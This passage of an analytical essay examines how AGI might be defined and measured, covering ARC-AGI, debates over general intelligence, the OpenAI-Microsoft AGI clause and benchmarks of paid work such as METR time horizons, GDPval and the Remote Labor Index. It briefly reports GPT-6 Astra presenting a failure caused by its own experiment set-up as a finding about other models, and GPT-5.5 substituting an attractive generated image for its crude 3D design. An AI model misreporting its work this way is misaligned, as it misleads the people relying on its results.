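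Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI and a co-author of the ten-ability definition, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI. He was pleased that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio reported in the same article that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in November and that users were complaining about its failures.

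The games also test only brief learning. The designers intended people to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes, whereas an apprentice electrician learns for years and has to remember mistakes from months earlier. A machine could get full marks and forget every game as soon as it ended. Such a machine would do poorly on memory storage, one of the abilities in the ten-ability definition, and Burnell and colleagues likewise want machines to retain new skills over time. A machine that passed all three tests would have a much better claim to general intelligence than one that passed only ARC-AGI-3.

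Chollet and his colleagues can reply that no single version of ARC-AGI was meant to determine whether a machine is AGI. They built the series to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target", and they make a new version as machines master the old one. This is a sensible way to guide research, but passing the current test never establishes that a machine is AGI. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation in its next benchmarks.

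## The view that no definition of AGI will serve

Chollet and Google DeepMind disagree about what to measure, but both assume that general intelligence exists and can be measured. Critics who think the search for a definition is a mistake make three arguments. Some deny that general intelligence exists. Some think "AGI" is partly a term of praise, so no evidence could settle when to use it. Others think the term mostly helps people who have something to sell. These arguments often appear together, but a person can accept any one and reject the other two.

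### Whether general intelligence exists

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She reasons that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with others. Young children's fast-changing minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them bad at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

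The usual evidence against her is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, called g. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist who disputes this, told the magazine that such tests are snapshots of a culture's current values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes that almost no one could have passed a few hundred years ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors. MIRI, however, reported in 2013 that psychologists generally accept g alongside more specific abilities.

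A definition of AGI doesn't depend on who is right about g, which describes how test scores vary from one person to another. A machine could read, plan, remember and learn as well as an adult even if nothing connected these abilities. Gopnik's trade-off is a good reason to doubt that one machine will be the best at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could be as versatile as an adult, because adults are versatile despite having the same trade-off.

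Abilities may also divide differently in machines. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which fits Gopnik's picture of separate abilities. But Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine gains a much broader capacity by mastering it.

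The AI pioneer Yann LeCun reaches Gopnik's conclusion with a different argument. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors take the common definition of AGI as a machine that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are "truly general". They think AGI is a flawed concept even in its most coherent form, and that AI should specialise.

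People can't be general in the strictest sense, because they can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting what they see. Suppose an eye has only 60 light sensors, each either on or off. It can receive 2^60 patterns, or about 10^18. A rule for sorting them into "cat" and "not a cat" has to give an answer for every pattern, so there are 2^(2^60) possible rules, and writing down a typical one takes about 10^18 bits. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections, so each connection would have to store more than 10,000 bits to hold a single such rule. Real eyes have over 100 million sensors, so the number of possible rules is far larger still.

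But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives them almost no weight for that reason. The usual meaning of AGI, a machine about as broad as a person, also doesn't require people to be general in this strict sense. LeCun and his colleagues argue more convincingly against using the word "general" than against the idea of AGI.

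They also define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can fill in skills that people lack. Someone would still have to decide what is important, and the standard is higher than most definitions of AGI. It also requires a great deal of breadth, even though the proposal favours specialisation.

### A word that describes and praises

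In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", drawn from politics, art and morality. People never stop disagreeing about where these words apply, even when none of them is confused, because using one both describes something and judges it. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers, for example, and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities. By contrast, two doctors who agree on a patient's temperature will rarely disagree about whether the patient has a fever.

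Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence", and with it "general intelligence", has several of the features that Gallie listed:

- It expresses approval, since to call a machine intelligent is to credit it with an achievement.
- It has several parts, such as knowledge, learning and reasoning, which people can rank differently.
- New cases can change how people use it, as language models did.
- Rival groups know that the others use it differently, and turn this to their own advantage.

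In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that their critics largely agreed about what the model had done and disputed only whether it counted as general intelligence. Recent definitions measure breadth of performance, a profile of abilities or efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones describes these as separate quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity". A better measurement of one won't persuade someone who cares about another.

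Gallie also required the rival groups to share an exemplar, a case they all accept as genuine. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The obvious exemplar is a human being, which most people in the debate would accept, but Gopnik and LeCun would not.

If the disagreement is of this kind, it will continue after machines have passed every threshold that anyone now proposes. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, argues instead that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really crossed the line, so the dispute is evidence that AGI has not arrived. That reasoning would work for a question that measurement can settle, such as whether water is boiling, but it is weak here because people use "AGI" partly as praise.

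People do agree about some cases. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and hardly anyone would deny that a machine was AGI if it did every job, improved itself and made discoveries. They disagree about the machines in between. A body with enough authority can also settle how to use a word for a particular purpose. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and astronomers can apply it even though many people still object.

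Aguilera Briones doesn't conclude that people should stop defining AGI, but recommends that any institution relying on a definition establish who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a machine has met it and who may revise it. This is sensible advice for a regulator, who needs a rule that people can challenge and correct more than one that everybody finds true.

### Whom the word serves

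The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the companies trying to build it, or fit the beliefs of a fringe following. On their account, the term inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it. It also suggests that a program good at predicting words can run social services or solve climate change, which gives governments an excuse not to deal with such problems now. They say that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

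Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing was doubtful in 2025 and is wrong about the models of late 2026, which prove theorems and write software. Their point about interests doesn't depend on that description, but a word can be useful to a salesman and still have a clear meaning, as "waterproof" does. The people who first used "AGI" also had little to gain from it. Gubrud was warning of an arms race, and Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

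Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has often disparaged the term AGI. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. But Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that early that year he was also eager to say that AGI was imminent. That summer he told a conference that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because even the same person will often define it differently, AI Magazine (2025) reports. In August, when CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer, he called AGI "not a super useful term", in an interview that Newsio (2025) reposted.

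OpenAI's leaders still use the term AGI. Huxiu collected three answers they gave within about ten days around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had come 80% of the way. Greg Brockman, its president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

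A company can benefit from the vagueness of the term "AGI" as well as from the term itself. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a project that is close to building AGI, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can say when OpenAI would have to keep that promise.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under a contract that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI's board decided the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, this was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world. The contract became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and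 OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI added a second trigger, called "sufficient AGI". To meet it, says The Decoder, relying on The Information, OpenAI's board would have to determine that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors, including Microsoft.

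The clause reportedly required only that the AI be *capable* of earning the specified profit. Applying it therefore meant forecasting what the AI could earn, and the two sides had opposite interests in that forecast. This may be why Microsoft had to approve the method for making it. Actual profits would have been easier to check, since auditors already examine company accounts, but they might have come very late. When the threshold became known, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

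Profit is also a poor measure of how general a machine is. Suppose two companies own identical machines that can do any office job. One has no competitors and earns $100 billion. The other has five rivals with equally good machines, has to cut its prices almost to the cost of electricity, and earns next to nothing. Under a profit test, only the first company has AGI. A third company might pass by earning $100 billion from a program that only chooses which advertisements to show. The threshold in the contract had even less to do with intelligence, because it came from the terms of the investment. Microsoft's figure had gone up by 2025, although no one had found general intelligence to be harder than expected.

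Microsoft was more worried about the board's power to declare AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that the company feared OpenAI would do so too early. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed "AGI hype" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. During the negotiations, the companies also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold.

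In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement did not explain how the companies would choose its members or what test the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

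Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would last through 2032 and no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

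These negotiations support Hanna and Bender's claim that companies choose definitions to suit their finances. OpenAI held on to a trigger that its own board controlled, while Microsoft pressed for a later one or none. Replacing the definition with a date, the end of 2032, gave the companies a term that is easier to agree on but doesn't serve the original clause's purpose. If OpenAI builds a world-changing machine in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for at least four more years, although other companies may have one too.

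### Working without a definition

People often do useful work with words they can't define. Muehlhauser makes this reply in the MIRI article, using "number" and "self-driving car" as examples. People counted sheep and calculated taxes for thousands of years before nineteenth-century mathematicians gave a rigorous definition of number. Engineers built cars that steered themselves before anyone had agreed how much driver help a self-driving car could need. On this view, researchers can study how to build AGI, or how to make it safe, without first agreeing on what counts as AGI.

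For self-driving cars, this stopped being enough once companies were selling them and courts had to decide who was to blame for a crash. It then mattered a great deal whether the car or the person had been driving.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in June 2026. He compared progress towards AGI to driving towards the San Francisco Bay Area, whose vague boundaries matter only on arrival. A driver leaving Chicago has to go west, and can do so for two days without knowing whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area.

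Irving's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a vague word makes all planning impossible, but it assumes that the destination is still far away and that everyone is going to the same place. Three months after Irving made it, Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, so by OpenAI's account the destination is already close. It is a more serious problem than a vague border if some passengers want San Francisco and others San Diego. A company that wants to replace office workers and a researcher who wants a machine that learns from a few examples may agree on the route for a while, but they could still end up far apart.

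Another option is to replace the term "AGI" with several thresholds and measure each separately. Altman told Bloomberg that this was the purpose of OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. He said that, for each level, some people would call it AGI. A forecaster, an employer and a regulator could each track the level that mattered to them without having to agree on what AGI means.

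A new name does not by itself make the goal easier to measure. Huxiu notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because AGI sounds too much like science fiction, but "powerful" is no easier to measure than "general". OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they will "define what that means" when they get there, according to The Decoder. If they define it after building the machine, they can choose a definition that the machine already meets.

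Separate thresholds are still an improvement, provided somebody writes down the test for each beforehand. People who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent may well agree on whether it can do a bookkeeper's job for a month without supervision. A law or contract could then tie each consequence to the ability that justifies it. For example, automated AI research could trigger safety checks, and the automation of jobs could trigger help for displaced workers. The three-part definition could be split in the same way, into separate thresholds for jobs, self-improvement and invention.

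## Whether passing tests on paid tasks shows that a machine can do a job

A threshold for jobs needs a way of counting how much of them a machine can do. Imagine an economy with three kinds of job, each consisting of ten tasks:

| Job | Workers | Yearly pay | Tasks the machine can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $40,000 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 30 | $80,000 | 9 of 10 |
| C | 10 | $120,000 | 10 of 10 |

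The machine can do 28 of the 30 tasks (93%), but only one of the three jobs (33%) from start to finish. That job accounts for 20% of all wages and 10% of the workers. The claim that the machine can do "most work" is therefore true only if work is measured in tasks rather than jobs, wages or workers.

How much the missing tasks matter depends on what they are. If job A is bookkeeping and the machine can't scan paper receipts, six people working full time could do the scanning that 60 used to do as part of their jobs, assuming each task takes a tenth of the working day. If the machine can't spot suspicious invoices, somebody may have to check them all, and the employer would save much less.

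How often the machine gets a task right also matters. Suppose a project has twenty steps, the machine does each one correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. It will finish the project correctly only 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). To succeed on 95% of projects, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the machine never notices them. If the machine with 95% accuracy per step caught and corrected half of its mistakes, it would succeed on 60% of projects.

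Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who studies how well AI does freelance work, thinks reliability is the main problem. She says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that AI agents can do parts of a project but mostly can't complete all of it reliably. She gives the example of a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

### Real freelance projects

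Sehwag helped build the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which comes closer than most benchmarks to testing paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done. In one, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took over 100 hours. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version.

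Three people then compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

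Whether Grok 4 or GPT-5 ranked higher depended on whether completed projects were measured by number or by dollar value. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more, $1,180 against $858.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder gives 16.1%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

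Better working conditions account for some of this rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had an hour in total and little of the relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. A fair test should give a machine proper tools, since freelancers have them, but the sixfold rise doesn't mean the models alone became six times better.

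### Who judges the work

A testable definition needs judges who agree. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but almost all the work was unacceptable, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

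Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated one. This was an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the machine's. The researchers adjusted it until its average for several older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
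| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated the new models' success two- to threefold, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety explains the overstatement with a project in which GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. The model's 3D design was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the design. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. A company that relied on an automated judge could therefore announce that its machine did a job well when no client would accept the work.

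Outsiders can inspect only ten of the 240 projects. Keeping the others private stops developers from training models on them, but also makes the index harder to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviews benchmarks, gives the verdict "Not enough info" on its page *Remote Labor Index*.

The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it involves talking to the client, project management because it involves a team, and improving a website's search ranking because the results take time to appear. The projects they kept cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance site they used. They accept that an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at work they did not test.

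### How long a task takes people

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. To find a model's "time horizon", it does the following:

1. It pays professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the model on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need.
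4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

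Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.8. So a model with a two-hour time horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes, and few employers would keep a bookkeeper who failed that often. If the same curve held for higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

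METR (2026) does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. Even a few faulty tasks would ruin the result. If 2% were impossible, for example, no model could reach 99%, and every model would have a horizon of zero.

The failures tend to recur on the same tasks, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than a 50% chance of success on every task, provided the employer can tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 will reliably complete.

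Later models have much longer horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, by METR's count. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so these tasks can no longer give a precise horizon for the strongest models.

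The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people's times, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

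Equal increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

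### Why the two measures disagree

These measures gave very different results for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, so it should have completed around half of the projects if the horizon applied to all work.

The Center for AI Safety looked for a time horizon in its own data and found none, since the models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and possibly did a little better. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it at all. Yet the models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A project may take a person a long time because it involves fiddly work that a machine does quickly, while a short task may need an ability that the machine lacks.

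The two tests also cover different work and score it differently. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. It also expects time horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. If a model's horizon were 12 hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another field, it could handle only seven-minute tasks there. An employer therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to work out which other jobs a machine can do.

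METR's update of November 2026 addresses some of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at work that required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

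### Office work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more occupations than either of these tests. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and chose 44 occupations in them that people do largely on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quotation for a possible client. Other experts compare the machine's result with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

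Brand and Burnham, who work at Epoch AI, compared it with the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI with a list of correct facts | 30% |
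| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | People | 74% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% on GDPval by winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%. OpenAI and other companies have released much stronger models since then, so that score is a minimum for what machines could do by late 2026.

The 74% comes from comparing the model's work with one professional's, so it doesn't mean that the model could do 74% of the jobs. A second professional of equal ability would win only about half of these comparisons if the judges never called a tie, which makes the 74% impressive. But it doesn't show how often the model's work was good enough to use. A quotation that was worse than the professional's might still be acceptable, or it might contain an error that loses the client.

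The tasks are also easier than the same work in an office. The machine gets everything it needs in the instructions and files or can look it up on the web, whereas an account manager may have to ask colleagues which discount applies. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

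The researcher Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called predicting job automation from benchmarks like this "fundamentally flawed". He thought GDPval was the best candidate for this, but models beat people on it shortly after its release.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing work for a benchmark by its share of the economy, because many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection suits investors who want to know where the strongest models will matter most, but it would be a poor test of whether a machine can do most jobs, since it leaves out many ordinary ones.

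### Epoch's tests on its own jobs

Some of Epoch AI's researchers tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on their own. Ho made the first attempt in February 2026, and AI failed every task he gave it. In October his colleagues published a larger test, in which six models did 11 tasks from Epoch's regular work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five kinds of task:

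- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive tools for exploring data
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model received roughly the information that a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The evaluators then judged the work against a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

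The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if a person had submitted the work, they would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The score therefore doesn't show that Epoch could hand 65% of the work to the models. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a discovery about those models, although its own set-up had caused the problem. An experiment with that mistake is worthless until somebody finds the mistake, however many other requirements the experiment meets.

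The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at using judgement or picking up a style from examples. Epoch had shown Fable 5.1 many of its graphics, but the model still designed a badly cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses but makes the average score a worse measure of how much of the work machines can do. If Epoch removed every task that models mastered, the score would never reach 100%, just as machines could never do "most jobs" if people kept replacing the jobs on the list.

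In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, so leading on benchmarks was not enough to meet that standard.

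The test is harsher than a real job in one respect, because the models get no feedback. If a new employee's first chart was too cluttered, a colleague would tell them and they would make a better one the next day. A fairer trial would give the models the same comments and check whether their work improved. Eleven tasks at one research organisation also can't show how the models would do as receptionists or paralegals.

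### Why tasks do not add up to a job

Brand and Burnham's main argument is that even full marks on all three benchmarks they reviewed would not show that a machine could replace a worker. Each task begins with complete instructions and ends when the machine hands in its work. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants, decide which task is worth doing, and fit it around other work. The client may then change their mind. Brand and Burnham think that instead of being replaced, workers would hand over individual tasks and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

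METR denies for similar reasons that a model with an eight-hour time horizon could automate all jobs. METR bases its task times on people new to the project, and an experienced employee who knows the software and its history might do in an hour what takes a newcomer eight. Most human projects that last for months also require people to work together, unlike METR's tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but the definition he uses covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and deliberately leaves out most actual jobs.

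Someone who favours task tests can reasonably reply that planning, asking questions and dealing with interruptions are tasks too, and that benchmarks should add them if they leave them out. The benchmark ORGWorld is an attempt to do this. It simulates nine-hour working days at 56 companies. The machine has a handbook of 29 documents, nine workplace systems and 15 simulated colleagues. Routine requests arrive while it is working on larger projects with other departments, and new tasks can come up during the day. It passes only if it meets all its responsibilities and does nothing the rules forbid.

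Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of these simulated workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). So the best models can do a good deal of the work that connects one task to the next, but they are still far from reliable. If Fable 5.2 had a 69.6% chance of passing each day, it would pass all five days of a workweek only 16% of the time. Many human employees might not manage a perfect week either, so a human score is needed to judge whether 100% is the right standard.

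Simulated colleagues are also easier to test with than real ones, who may take offence, leave the company or remember promises made months earlier. A test that includes more of these behaviours is closer to a trial period in an actual job, but it takes longer.

Responsibility is harder to turn into a task. When an accountant signs a company's accounts, clients can sue her and her profession can take away her licence if the accounts are wrong. A machine might prepare the same accounts perfectly but be unable to sign them, because the law requires a person to do so. If signing counts as part of the job, the machine can't do the whole job unless the law changes, however capable it becomes. A definition of AGI based on capability should therefore include the judgement needed to prepare the accounts but not the legal power to sign them.

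Task tests are better at showing that a machine can't do a job than that it can. If a machine with proper tools regularly fails at tasks essential to a job, it can't do that job. If it passes, it may still fail at something the testers left out. Mazeika and colleagues make the best case for a broader conclusion. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without training aimed at the test, would probably have general skills that it could use in new jobs, unlike a pocket calculator. This is plausible for an AI that can do all remote work, but much less so for one that can do 240 projects that exclude teamwork and conversation.

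### Why the economy cannot settle it

Looking at what employers actually do might avoid these problems. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than benchmark scores.

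They suggest that the machines' work is often not quite good enough. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. A machine can draft it almost instantly, but she needs 20 minutes to check the draft, and has to write the report herself if the draft is bad. Each report then takes her 41 minutes on average if 65% of the drafts are good, and 23 minutes if 95% are. In the second case the machine produces nearly all the reports, but the firm still needs someone to check them. That need ends only when the firm trusts the machine enough to stop checking, and at that point a small improvement in reliability could have a large effect on employment.

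But adoption can be slow for reasons unrelated to ability. Kan and colleagues, for example, think the best models already cost too much for many tasks they could do. Nobody can tell from the economy's output alone whether a machine is failing at the work or hasn't been asked to do it.

Employment is no easier to interpret. Suppose a machine takes over half the work of a translation agency with ten translators. If demand stays the same, the agency needs only five, but if lower prices double demand, it needs all ten, even though the machine's ability is the same. Employment can also fall because of a recession or high interest rates, so a fall would not prove that machines had learned to do the jobs. Nilsson therefore had good reason to test whether machines could do jobs rather than whether they had replaced workers.

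The Remote Labor Index measures "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of its projects would fall if clients always chose the cheapest acceptable version. Suppose one project costs $200 and another $800, and a machine can do only the first acceptably, for $50. The total falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%, whether or not any client has hired the machine. This figure depends on human judges and on the choice of projects, but an economist could compare it with what clients actually spend to see how much of the possible saving they have yet to make.

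### The survey puzzle

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. The difference between tasks and jobs is also relevant to this 69-year gap.

These answers are hard to reconcile. In the economy of three jobs, a machine could do most of the tasks (93%) but only 33% of the jobs. Yet a machine that did all of the tasks would also do all of the jobs, unless a job contains something that isn't a task.

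Some respondents may have thought that a job includes more than its tasks, such as responsibility or knowing what needs doing. Others may have pictured writing a memo or sorting parcels when they read "every task", and surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation". Anyone who pictured only short, well-defined tasks was making much the same mistake as someone who treats a high score on GDPval as proof that a machine can do 44 occupations.

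Even specialists' forecasts about AI can go out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March, seven weeks later, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

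## Whether physical work has to count

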